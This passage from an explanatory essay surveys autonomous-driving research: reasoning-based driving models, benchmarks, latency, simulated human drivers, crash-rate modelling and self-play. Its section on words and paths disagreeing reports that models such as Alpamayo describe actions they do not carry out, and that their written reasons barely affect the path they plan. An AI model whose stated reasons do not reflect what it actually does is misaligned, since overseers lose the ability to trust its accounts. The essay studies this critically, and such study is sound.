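*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a model that works as follows:

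1. Software divides the images from two forward cameras into patches and converts each patch into a vector. The network receives these together with the car's recent motion.
2. The language model writes a short account that links a driving decision to its causes, for example that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A second network, the path decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into accelerations and curvatures for about the next six seconds.
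4. A standard formula for vehicle motion converts these into a path.

To teach the model to write such accounts, NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video clips. Each label names one of 15 decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, and lists only causes visible before the car acted. NVIDIA restricted the causes this way because explanations in earlier datasets sometimes cited irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, or events that had not happened yet.

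*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. The first describes the traffic and then writes an instruction, such as to slow down rapidly and move slightly to the right before stopping for a sign. The second receives the camera image and the instruction, but not the traffic description, and produces the path.

Both teams report larger gains in difficult scenes than in ordinary ones. In NVIDIA's hard scenes, training the network on written causes rather than on paths alone cut the error of the best of six predicted paths from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In a simulated test of 75 difficult scenes, the car left the road in 11% of scenes, down from 17%. NVIDIA also claims 25% fewer close encounters with other road users, but this was a fall from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one of the 75 scenes and well within the margin of error.

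Gao and colleagues tested SteerVLA on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. It scored 90.71 out of 100, 4.77 points more than SimLingo, the best earlier system in their comparison. On 11 scenarios the researchers classed as long-tail, the lead grew to 8.04 points, with the largest gains at roadworks, accidents and blocked intersections. But a version with two models and simpler labels already scored 88.81 on the full set, so more than half of the overall gain came from dividing the work between two models rather than from the richer labels.

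The test is also weak evidence of how SteerVLA handles situations missing from its training data. SteerVLA trained on SimLingo's driving data from CARLA. Roadworks and accidents may be rare on real roads but not in that data, and SimLingo did much worse when Fail2Drive changed the situations. Gao and colleagues found that SteerVLA performed only about as well as existing methods on recordings of real driving.

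### KITScenes LongTail

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on recordings from real roads that the models had not trained on. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. Six cameras cover the car's full surroundings, and each scenario comes with an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". In some scenarios the car cannot carry out the instruction, for instance because of oncoming traffic.

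The scenarios include road closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather. They also include night driving and lane changes at over 100 km/h. Few human drivers would consider either unusual, but Wagner and colleagues count them as long-tail because they are uncommon or absent in nuScenes, an older, widely used dataset.

Several different paths can be acceptable in the same scene, so the researchers devised a multi-manoeuvre score. They compare the planned path with three reference paths for that scene, find the closest, and start from its value:

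| The closest reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| Drives as the expert did | 10 |
| Makes the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| Is reasonable but ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 |

For the top three rows, the researchers multiply the value by the plan's similarity to the reference, and subtract up to two points for a jerky or winding path. A plan that matches the wrong-speed path with a similarity of 0.75 would get 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 before any deduction for discomfort. On drives from a CARLA test, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with the closed-loop result. The correlation for plain distance from the expert's path was −0.45; it should be negative because a larger distance is worse.

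The table below shows the results for models built for driving. The last two columns give the results when the researchers removed the written reasoning, and when they had a simple vehicle model carry out the actions described in that reasoning.

| Model | Writes reasons? | Score | All described actions match the path | Score without reasoning | Score when carrying out the described actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
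| UniAD | No | 3.29 | – | – | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | – | – | – |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 29% | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 39% | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 16% | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 14% | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models did, but AutoVLA scored below two of the models that write no reasons. None did well, and even Alpamayo 2 had a median of 3.5, the score for a path that resembles none of the references. The models also differ in much more than reasoning. For example, Alpamayo-R1, an earlier Alpamayo model, learned from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries.

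### When the words and the path disagree

Wagner and colleagues checked whether a model's planned path matched the actions it described in words. They used a small text classifier to extract the steering and speed change described for the first three seconds and for the last two, then compared these four actions with the planned path. In one kind of mismatch, a model writes that its lane is partly closed and that it will slow down and steer left, but then plans to go straight at the same speed.

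Across ten models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, all four actions matched in 3% to 50% of scenarios. Requiring all four to match is strict, and individual actions matched 50% to 77% of the time. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten models, but all four actions matched in only 14% of its scenarios.

For eight of the ten models, carrying out the described actions scored better than following the model's own path. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, whose paths scored better than their descriptions. Wagner and colleagues infer that the reasoning is usually right and that the models fail to turn it into motion. But part of the improvement may come from tuning, because the researchers tuned their vehicle model on expert drives from their own dataset and did not tune the driving models on them. Short descriptions also leave out a lot of detail. Even the expert's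 real actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when the researchers reduced them to such commands and ran them through the vehicle model.

Removing the reasoning hardly changed the scores, and three of the four models did slightly better without it. In another test, the researchers made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, but the models' driving paths remained largely sensible.

The design of these models helps explain this. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that Alpamayo's path decoder uses everything the language model has computed from the images and the car's motion, as well as the written account. Training can therefore produce a decoder that makes little use of the account. In OneVL, a separate part of the network writes the account, so the path does not depend on it.

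NVIDIA had already found a mismatch between stated reasoning and planned path in *Alpamayo-R1*. Before the final training stage, the model sometimes wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but planned a path that stopped halfway and never moved again. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good reasoning, its reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between reasoning and path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 85%. Wagner and colleagues found lower agreement in later Alpamayo models, but they used a stricter measure on different roads, so their results do not contradict NVIDIA's. They do show that high agreement on a developer's own test may not hold on other tests.

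A written reason is therefore weak evidence of why a car acted. A robotaxi's log might contain a correct sentence about waiting for the sign to turn even if the car set off in front of the volunteer. People can also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions, like the officer who credited a sixth sense for leaving the burning house, but a driver seldom says "I'll wait for him" while driving off.

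### Paths that people prefer

WOD-E2E, the Waymo dataset of unusual scenes, uses human judgement to score plans. It contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long and filmed with eight cameras. At a chosen moment in a segment, expert raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one must score above 6. A planner scores well if its path is close to one the raters scored highly.

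Xu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to automatic measures. Distance from the recorded path penalizes a planner for passing an obstacle on the left when the driver passed it on the right. Collision measures need the exact position and future movement of every object, which nobody can label for a flock of birds. Such measures also heavily penalize leaving the road, although a careful driver might put two wheels on the verge to avoid something worse.

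Poutine, a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning, won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset. But Xu and colleagues note that the leading entries also included systems with no language model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the results of models with language vary more than those of models without it. Poutine's win also doesn't show that its paths were safe, since the rebuilt version that Sun and colleagues tested often added threats.

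### Reasoning or more data

The argument for reasoning is that a driver who can work out what a loose pole means doesn't need a recording of a volunteer holding one. If that is right, reasoning should help more in difficult scenes, which is where both NVIDIA and Gao and colleagues found larger gains.

But more data and larger networks helped the same kind of model. In *Alpamayo-R1*, increasing the training set from 100,000 to 2 million clips reduced the path error on general driving by 14%, and enlarging the language model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced it by 11%. Training on written causes reduced the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and 13% in hard ones. Nearly all the benefit of extra clips came from the first 500,000, which is consistent with the argument that more of the same recordings will not be enough. However, NVIDIA measured this on general driving and kept the number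 of training steps fixed, so the result does not show how much extra clips would help with rare events.

Systems that reason in words also need data, though of a different kind from more miles of driving, so reasoning is only partly an alternative to data. Whatever a language model has learned about snowmen comes from an enormous amount of text and pictures, and NVIDIA had to label 700,000 clips to teach its model to give reasons.

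The timing of the reasoning also matters. NVIDIA's model drove better after training on written causes, while Wagner and colleagues found that other models drove about as well when they wrote nothing. Both results could hold if explanations in the training data help a network attend to the right things, such as the barrier rather than the weather, and the sentences it writes while driving add little. The benefit would then come from better labels rather than from reasoning about a new scene. Fail2Drive's results don't clearly show whether language models help in unfamiliar situations. Of the seven policies it tested, the two with language models had the smallest and second-largest drops in success.

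### The time a sentence takes

SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to produce an instruction and a path. The simulator can pause traffic during that time, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres. When a car is closing quickly on a nearly stationary vehicle, XMind's risk scale reaches its maximum three seconds before impact. If SteerVLA started computing then, its answer would arrive about half a second before impact. Gao and colleagues did not try to make the system fast, but they expect standard techniques to help.

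NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. The model's written reasoning is short, and its decoder produces the whole path without generating it number by number. Actor-Reasoner instead uses its memory to supply an action while the language model is still working.

How much the delay matters depends on the edge case. If a scooter falls into the lane, the car has to brake or swerve before reasoning through even a short sentence could improve the decision much. The car has more time with the volunteer holding the stop sign, because it should stop at the line anyway and can spend several seconds working out who controls the sign before it moves.

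## How simulators represent human drivers

When a car waits for the volunteer to turn the stop sign, the drivers behind it also have to decide what to do. Most will wait, but one may overtake and another may be looking at a phone. In a simulator, software controls these other drivers, so a car's test result depends partly on how well the software imitates people, as the *nuPlan-R* results suggested.

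Simulated drivers get their behaviour from formulas, recordings of real drivers, neural networks trained on such recordings, or psychological models of how people notice and respond to danger.

### Replaying a recording

In a replay, the simulator takes the positions, headings and speeds that a sensor-equipped car recorded and moves every road user along the same path at the same times. The motion looks exactly like human driving because people produced it, and it includes hesitations and odd manoeuvres that a modeller would not think to write into a formula.

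Replayed traffic becomes unrealistic when the car under test does something the recording car did not. Suppose the recording car drove straight through a junction with a van close behind it, and the tested car stops there. The replayed van keeps its recorded speed and hits the tested car. A real van driver would have had a chance to brake, so the collision is not evidence that the tested car drove badly. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, point out that any departure from the recorded paths breaks the interaction in this way.

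A replay repeats the decisions a human driver made but cannot make new ones. If a recorded driver slowed for a worker with a sign, the replayed driver slows at the same spot even after a tester has removed the worker.

### A formula for following

Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, found that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically control other vehicles by replaying recordings or by applying simple rules. One of the best-known rules is the Intelligent Driver Model, which three physicists published in 2000 and from which Dauner and colleagues later built PDM-Closed. Its inputs are the driver's speed *v*, the gap *s* to whatever is ahead, and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing. Its output is an acceleration:

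acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here *v₀* is the driver's desired speed, *a* is the strongest acceleration they use, and *b* is the braking they find comfortable. The gap they want, *s\**, is the sum of a minimum gap *s₀*, the distance covered in a chosen headway time *T*, and a margin for closing speed.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 m/s, wants to travel at 15 m/s, and comes within 20 metres of a stationary object. Let the minimum gap be 2 metres, the headway 1.5 seconds, *a* = 1.5 m/s² and *b* = 2 m/s².

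1. The wanted gap is 2 + 15 + 100/3.46 = 45.9 metres.
2. The real gap is 20 metres, so the last term is (45.9/20)² = 5.26.
3. The speed term is (10/15)⁴ = 0.20.
4. The acceleration is 1.5 × (1 − 0.20 − 5.26) = −6.7 m/s².

This is very hard braking. A steady 2.8 m/s² would be enough to stop the car two metres short, but the formula gives a higher value because the gap is less than half the gap the driver wants.

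The formula gives the same 6.7 m/s² for a concrete block, a paper bag and a flock of pigeons, because it has no term for what the object is. An engineer could set the simulator to ignore paper bags, but then the last term disappears and the driver speeds up at 1.2 m/s² as if the road were empty. Either way, somebody has judged the bag before the formula is applied. A person might ease off a little until the bag moves in the wind and is clearly light, but the formula cannot produce that response.

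Changing the parameters makes the simulated driver more or less cautious. With a headway of 0.8 seconds and *b* = 3, the same driver brakes at only 3.0 m/s², but it brakes less for the block as well as for the bag.

Rahmani and colleagues say that such models capture important features of traffic as a whole but struggle to reproduce how much individual drivers vary and adapt. Lu and colleagues say that the simulated drivers are also too accommodating. If simulated drivers always make room, a car that cuts in aggressively may pass a test that it would fail among human drivers.

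### Predicting the next half-second of movement

Engineers can also train a network on recordings so that its simulated road users react. SMART, a well-known example, generates traffic in much the way that a language model generates text. Language models predict the next token, usually a piece of a word, and SMART predicts the next piece of movement. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, describe a version that works as follows:

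1. Before training, software cuts recorded movements into half-second pieces and picks out 2,048 typical ones. It does the same for the map, using 1,024 typical stretches of lane, each five metres long.
2. The network receives the map and the last second of every road user's movement.
3. For each road user, it assigns a probability to each of the 2,048 pieces of movement. The software draws one of the likelier pieces at random and moves the road user accordingly.
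4. The new positions go back into the network, and the process repeats. Sixteen rounds produce eight seconds of traffic.

The model that controls the simulated traffic is trained by imitation learning. Its input includes the tested car's movements, so a simulated van can brake when the car stops. The model chooses movements by random draw, so a van that yields in one run may go first in the next.

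Like Waymo's prediction network, SMART receives no information about the volunteer's handheld sign, so a simulated van driver could stop correctly only by following other cars or by luck.

### Scoring likeness to recordings

Researchers compare these simulators in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives the first second of a recorded scene and generates the next eight seconds 32 times. The scoring software then uses the 32 simulated continuations to estimate how probable the real one was. Roughly speaking, if a car was travelling at 10 m/s at some moment in the recording and at about that speed in 8 of the 32 simulations, the recorded speed gets a probability of 25%.

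The software repeats this for three groups of measures. The first covers speeds, accelerations and turning, the second covers distances to other road users, collisions and the time left before a collision, and the third covers the road edge and, since 2025, red lights. The software combines the results into a realism score, where higher is better. This method rewards a realistic range of behaviour, so if real drivers sometimes yield and sometimes go, a simulator whose drivers always go will score badly whenever the recorded driver yielded.

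Wang and colleagues used a random 2% of Waymo's validation scenes to test SMART and CAT-K, a version of SMART trained further on its own simulated drives. They tested each model with and without CRAFT, their own addition, in which a second network rates candidate movements and makes unreasonable ones less likely. The table gives the realism score and the share of scenes in which at least one moving vehicle broke a rule or crashed.

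| | Realism score | Collision | Off the road | Traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording replayed | – | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| SMART | 0.763 | 15.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 0.765 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 0.719 | 11.9% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.719 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% |

The recordings contain apparent collisions in one scene out of twenty, most of them probably caused by small errors in the recorded positions. The definitions are also strict. A vehicle counts as off the road if one corner crosses the edge, and waiting at a green light counts as a violation. The recordings are still a useful baseline, and SMART and CAT-K produced collisions in about three times as many scenes.

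CRAFT reduced all three kinds of failure but also lowered the realism score. Wang and colleagues think the score is partly to blame, because the recordings companies collect contain only what one car's sensors could detect. If a vehicle ahead brakes for an obstacle hidden from those sensors, the recording shows the braking but not its cause. A network trained on many such scenes learns to predict that vehicles will sometimes stop for no reason.

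In one example, a recorded vehicle slows down and disappears from the recording after about four seconds. In CAT-K's simulation, the vehicle slows in the same way and stops in the middle of an empty road. With CRAFT, it continues at a nearly constant speed, as a sensible driver would with nothing ahead. CAT-K's needless stop scored 0.612 for realism, while CRAFT's sensible driving scored 0.510.

So a simulated driver can score higher by staying close to the recording than by behaving sensibly. But one example does not show that this explains the whole drop from 0.765 to 0.719. With CRAFT, CAT-K's score for speed, acceleration and turning fell from 0.459 to 0.342, so the corrected vehicles may also move less like real ones.

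CRAFT's definition of sensible driving also has gaps. Wang and colleagues trained the second network on labels from software that applied written criteria, and they reused several of those criteria in the final test. Under one criterion, a vehicle behaves abnormally if it stops with no vehicle blocking the way, no red light and no sharp turn ahead, so a driver who stopped for the volunteer's sign would count as abnormal.

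Simulators can also give simulated drivers too much information. A simulated driver usually receives the position of every vehicle nearby, including those a building would hide from a real driver. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, built a simulated driver that receives information only about vehicles in its line of sight. At an American intersection, they compared it with SMART on five features of how drivers interact, such as how long they take to adjust their speed. Its mismatch with real drivers was between 39.9% and 87.1% smaller than SMART's. But they ran SMART with placeholder map data instead of the real road layout, which probably made it perform worse.

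### Modelling how people notice and respond

Psychologists have long used evidence accumulation models to explain how quickly people make simple choices, such as whether they have seen a word before. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to act. The usual equation is

dD = v dt + σ dW,

where *D* is the evidence gathered so far, *v* is now the strength of the evidence arriving at that moment, and σ dW is random noise. The person acts when *D* reaches a boundary.

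Suppose the boundary is 1 and a driver is closing on a lorry. If the lorry is slowing gently, evidence might accumulate at 0.5 per second, and the driver decides to brake after two seconds. If the lorry brakes hard, evidence might accumulate at 2 per second, and the decision takes half a second. Moving a foot to the brake adds a little time in both cases. A model with one fixed reaction time could not produce both results. The noise explains why the same driver responds sooner on one occasion than on another.

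With two boundaries, the model also predicts which of two actions a person takes, such as whether a driver turns through a gap in traffic or waits. Starting closer to one boundary represents a prior inclination toward that action. A driver in a hurry might start closer to "go" and need less evidence to accept the gap.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence-accumulation models to braking, crossing, overtaking and other decisions in traffic. Several comparisons suggest that these models describe the timing of responses better than models in which people react after a fixed delay or once a danger signal passes some level. But they did not consistently beat other kinds of model. Most of the publications that estimated the models' parameters pooled their participants, and most did not test their models on new data. So there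 is fairly good evidence that these models describe behaviour in known situations, but much less evidence that they predict it in new ones.

The modeller also has to choose what counts as evidence. For a lorry ahead, this could be how fast its image grows in the driver's view. For the volunteer, the modeller would have to decide that a loose pole is evidence for waiting, and how strong that evidence is compared with a missing vest. The modeller has to make the same decision to set the attention weights in the exemplar model. Once the evidence and its strength are chosen, an accumulation model can predict that a driver with conflicting evidence will hesitate, and for how long.

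It is also hard to decide when a driver's response time should start. A driver passing a side road expects a car waiting there to stay put. If the car creeps forward, it may only be edging up to the line. Surprise-based timing measures response time from the point at which events begin to contradict the driver's expectations, which may be later than the car's first movement. Waymo (2022) published a framework for modelling response timing when a crash is imminent, and a method for comparing its cars with a simulated attentive driver.

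Active inference combines these ideas with a choice of action. The simulated driver has probabilistic beliefs about what other people might do next and updates them with new observations. It then chooses the action with the best expected result, which includes the value of learning something useful. Slowing down near a person with a stop sign would be a good choice because it reduces the danger and gives the driver time to find out what the person is doing. This is close to what Koopman did when he saw the dog. However, the modeller still has to supply the possible explanations, so a driver model with no concept of a leash could not infer that one was there.

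### Models used as a yardstick

Companies and regulators use some of these models to judge automated cars. A reference driver model represents how an attentive human would respond in a conflict, and a tester checks whether the automated car does at least as well.

Waymo calls its earlier model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It describes NIEON as a consistent, always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population". Outperforming it should therefore be harder than outperforming an average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted.

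*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested Waymo's system and NIEON, a benchmark driver model, in reconstructions of fatal collisions. In 16 simulated conflicts where another road user created the danger, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Waymo's system did better in every conflict. The sample is small, however, and Waymo's researchers were comparing the company's own system with the company's own benchmark.

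NIEON also covers only part of what good drivers do. It starts from the automated car's position and speed when the conflict begins, so it cannot show whether a person would have slowed down earlier. A driver who expects a child to follow a ball into the street often slows down before there is any conflict to measure.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model that uses active inference (Waymo, 2026). Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology, and *Nature Communications* published the research. According to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human*, the model predicts people's responses to dangerous situations with high accuracy and is the first to combine different kinds of collision avoidance. That would make it a better benchmark for how well a car avoids crashes, but it would still not measure whether the car understood the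 volunteer. A car could misread the scene, set off too early and still avoid a collision because nobody happened to be in its way.

The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, known as R157, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which regulators can use to decide whether a person could have prevented a particular crash. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) ask how competent and careful these models are. If a model brakes later than a careful person would, regulators could approve a car that crashes where people would not. If it brakes too early, a car could fail the comparison despite driving as well as a good driver, and its maker might then make it brake unnecessarily.

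Modelling a single ideal driver also leaves out the differences between people. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that BERTHA, a European research project, has developed driver models meant to represent those differences.

### Why simulated drivers crash too rarely

Models used as benchmarks for human driving represent drivers at their best, but the simulated traffic around a tested car also has to include people driving very badly. A model fitted to ordinary driving tends to leave out such behavior.

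Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how large the omission is. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, together with a standard deviation showing how far the real value was likely to stray. They then divided each real error by that standard deviation. Many simulators assume that such deviations follow the normal, or Gaussian, bell curve. Chen and colleagues found that a formula they call the shifted power law fits much better:

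chance of a deviation larger than σ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k),

where *a* now sets the scale and *k* is a negative number. The further *k* is from zero, the more common extreme deviations are. For braking and accelerating at one site on a German motorway, they fitted *a* = 2.21 and *k* = −0.223, which gives these values:

| Deviation larger than | Normal curve | Shifted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 19% |
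| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.5% |

Real drivers stay close to the prediction more often than the normal curve implies, but they also stray very far from it more often. Averaged over all the datasets, deviations beyond five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the normal curve predicted. The power law overestimated their frequency only slightly.

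The factor of 71,000 is less alarming than it sounds. At this motorway site, 0.5% of moments is about one every 40 seconds, and drivers do not come close to crashing that often. Part of the mismatch is probably because the network's standard deviations were too small.

The simulated crashes are better evidence of the problem. Chen and colleagues simulated traffic in which drivers' deviations followed a normal distribution, and there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles. At the real rate of about two crashes per million miles, there would have been about 70. When the deviations followed the power law instead, the rate was 3.1 per million miles, which they found was not significantly different from the real one. But their test statistics imply that this figure comes from only about four crashes, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 per million miles.

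A simulator could match the real crash rate even if its drivers crashed for different reasons than people do. Chen and colleagues assume that the randomness left after accounting for the predicted standard deviation does not depend on the situation. A simulated driver therefore brakes too late because of an unlucky random draw, while a real driver may do so because a low sun hides the brake lights or because they think a volunteer is waving them on.

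In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that even detailed simulators produce too few of the situations that lead to severe crashes. One reason is that engineers usually vary each condition independently. Suppose a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of drives. A simulator that draws them independently will combine all three in one drive out of a million. If they instead occur only in heavy rain, which affects 2% of drives, and each occurs independently in half of those drives, all three will coincide in 2,500 drives out of a million. Each condition still occurs in 1% of drives in both cases, so checking the conditions one at a time would not reveal the difference.

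Simulated drivers are hard to make more realistic because detailed crash data is scarce. Li and colleagues note that police records cover millions of crashes but contain little detail about the seconds before impact. SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving, has that detail but captured only 1,000 to 2,000 crashes, most of them minor. Reactions also vary widely in emergencies, when some people brake hard, some swerve, and some freeze. A model of an average driver would not reproduce this variation, because few people respond with an average of braking and swerving.

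### Adding dangerous behaviour

One approach is to add the missing dangerous events deliberately and adjust their frequency to match crash statistics. NeuralNDE, from Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan, does this with a learned simulator that generates both ordinary driving and near-misses or crashes. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier simulator whose makers had to scale down its raw crash rate by several orders of magnitude before it was reasonable. After such a correction, a simulator can produce the right number of crashes even if its model of drivers is badly wrong.

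The same group later built an open-source simulator, described in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Its engineers define each dangerous behaviour by a trigger, an action and a probability. For a rear-end collision, the trigger could be coming within 20 metres of a vehicle going at least 5 m/s slower. The driver then has a small probability of failing to react. The engineers set the probabilities so that the simulated crash rate matches real crash data.

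If simulated drivers made mistakes only as often as real ones, the tested car would have to drive an enormous distance before it met many dangerous situations. TeraSim therefore uses reinforcement learning to make dangerous behaviour more frequent when it is likely to challenge the car, and corrects for this when calculating the crash rate. For example, if a mistake is 1,000 times as common as in reality, each crash it causes can count as a thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues report that this makes estimating a crash rate between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

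Researchers tested the planning module of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, and gave it perfect information about its surroundings. From about 6,000 simulated runs, they estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times their figure for human drivers. They did not compare this estimate with Autoware's crashes on real roads, so its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated drivers were.

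In one crash simulated in TeraSim, a driver cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a stop. After the other vehicle left, the Autoware car moved off very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. Engineers had written both drivers' mistakes, the aggressive cut-in and the failure to react, but nobody had planned the sequence, which exposed a fault in Autoware that a test of either mistake alone might have missed. TeraSim can therefore reveal unexpected combinations of mistakes, but only of mistakes that somebody thought of and wrote down.

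Crash records can supply simulators with driver mistakes that nobody had to script. Lu and colleagues built a system called CRAG that controls traffic with an ordinary motion network until it detects a risky situation. It then adjusts the network so that a nearby vehicle moves into a position resembling those in records of human crashes. The researchers report that CRAG produced more varied dangerous scenes than existing methods and let testers choose which kind of risk to generate.

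CRAG needs relatively few crash records because it reduces each moment to seven numbers describing the relative position, heading and speed of two vehicles. Those numbers are enough to reproduce how one vehicle came to hit another, but they do not include the reason. A driver who mistook the volunteer for a pedestrian would look the same in the data as one who was reading a message.

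## Can a simulator show judgement that nobody programmed or trained into it?

A simulated driver can misread the volunteer's stop sign if an engineer scripts the mistake or if a real driver once made it and the simulator copies the record. This fits the claim that a simulated driver can show judgement by resemblance only if somebody programmed it or a model learned it. Written out as an argument, the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

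1. A simulated driver does only what its program makes it do with the inputs it receives.
2. Whatever a program tends to do comes from code that people wrote or from training.
3. So a simulated driver can judge by resemblance only if people wrote that ability or training produced it.

### Two readings of the claim

On a weak reading, "training" covers anything that adjusts a network's internal numbers, including practice without human examples. This makes the second premise nearly true by definition. A random draw might make a simulated driver wait for the volunteer, but it could just as easily make the driver wait for nobody, so waiting would be luck rather than judgement. The weak reading doesn't distinguish simulated drivers from people, whose judgement comes from what they were born with and what they have learned since. It also doesn't help predict which unfamiliar scenes a simulated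 driver will handle well.

A simulator can produce events that nobody planned, because people who write a program do not foresee everything it will do. In the crash that TeraSim produced with the Autoware car, for example, engineers had written each driver's mistake, but nobody had planned the sequence. The premises therefore do not support the strong reading, that a simulator can show only behaviour that its makers foresaw or its data contained, though such a limit would matter a great deal for testing. But the crash involved only mistakes, so it leaves open whether a sensible response to a new scene can also arise without anyone having planned or recorded it.

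### Learning to drive without human examples

Self-play is a good test of the strong reading because the drivers never copy a person. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, a simulator that researchers at Apple built for this purpose. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software places up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at random on one of eight artificial maps and gives each a destination.
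2. A single network chooses every road user's actions. Its inputs include the road layout, stop lines and traffic lights, and the size, position and speed of nearby road users.
3. Road users gain reward for reaching their goals and keeping to their lane. They lose it for collisions, harsh movements, and running red lights or stop signs. The software varies the importance of each item at random, so some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic.
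4. A second network predicts how much reward will follow. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely. The software skips up to 80% of moments, those where the result was close to the prediction, so training concentrates on the less ordinary ones.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days. Early in training, the drivers crashed when several lanes narrowed to one, but after about 90 million kilometres they all got through reliably. By the end, they merged in turn at bottlenecks, made three-point turns to get away from an obstruction, and rerouted because of a blockage 156 metres ahead. Nobody had written a rule for merging in turn or recorded anyone doing it, so the strong reading is false as a claim about behaviour in general.

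The trained policy also beat the best specialised systems of the time on nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax (a simulator based on Waymo's recordings), though it had not trained on any of the three. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

Versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles in both nuPlan and Waymax, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these results as driving among recorded human drivers. The policy's most striking result, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from driving among copies of itself that the researchers had set to be careful. All the tests took place in simulation, and the policy received the positions of other road users and did not have to detect them in camera images. The results are good evidence that practice can produce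 competent driving, but weaker evidence that the policy would drive well around people.

### Competent driving that isn't human

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia built a similar system and examined which traffic rules it had learned. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

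The researchers had not penalized crossing a stop line, because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way" rather than "stop", so the result doesn't rule out self-play teaching a driver to use them. It shows what a policy learns when only collisions matter. Two cars can share a junction safely if one yields, and copies of the same policy can settle on a way of choosing which one that is different from the one people use. A person who expected a car on the side road to wait could then be in danger.

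In another test, the policy yielded to a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk only 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it avoided driving in front of them 85% of the time, usually by passing behind them.

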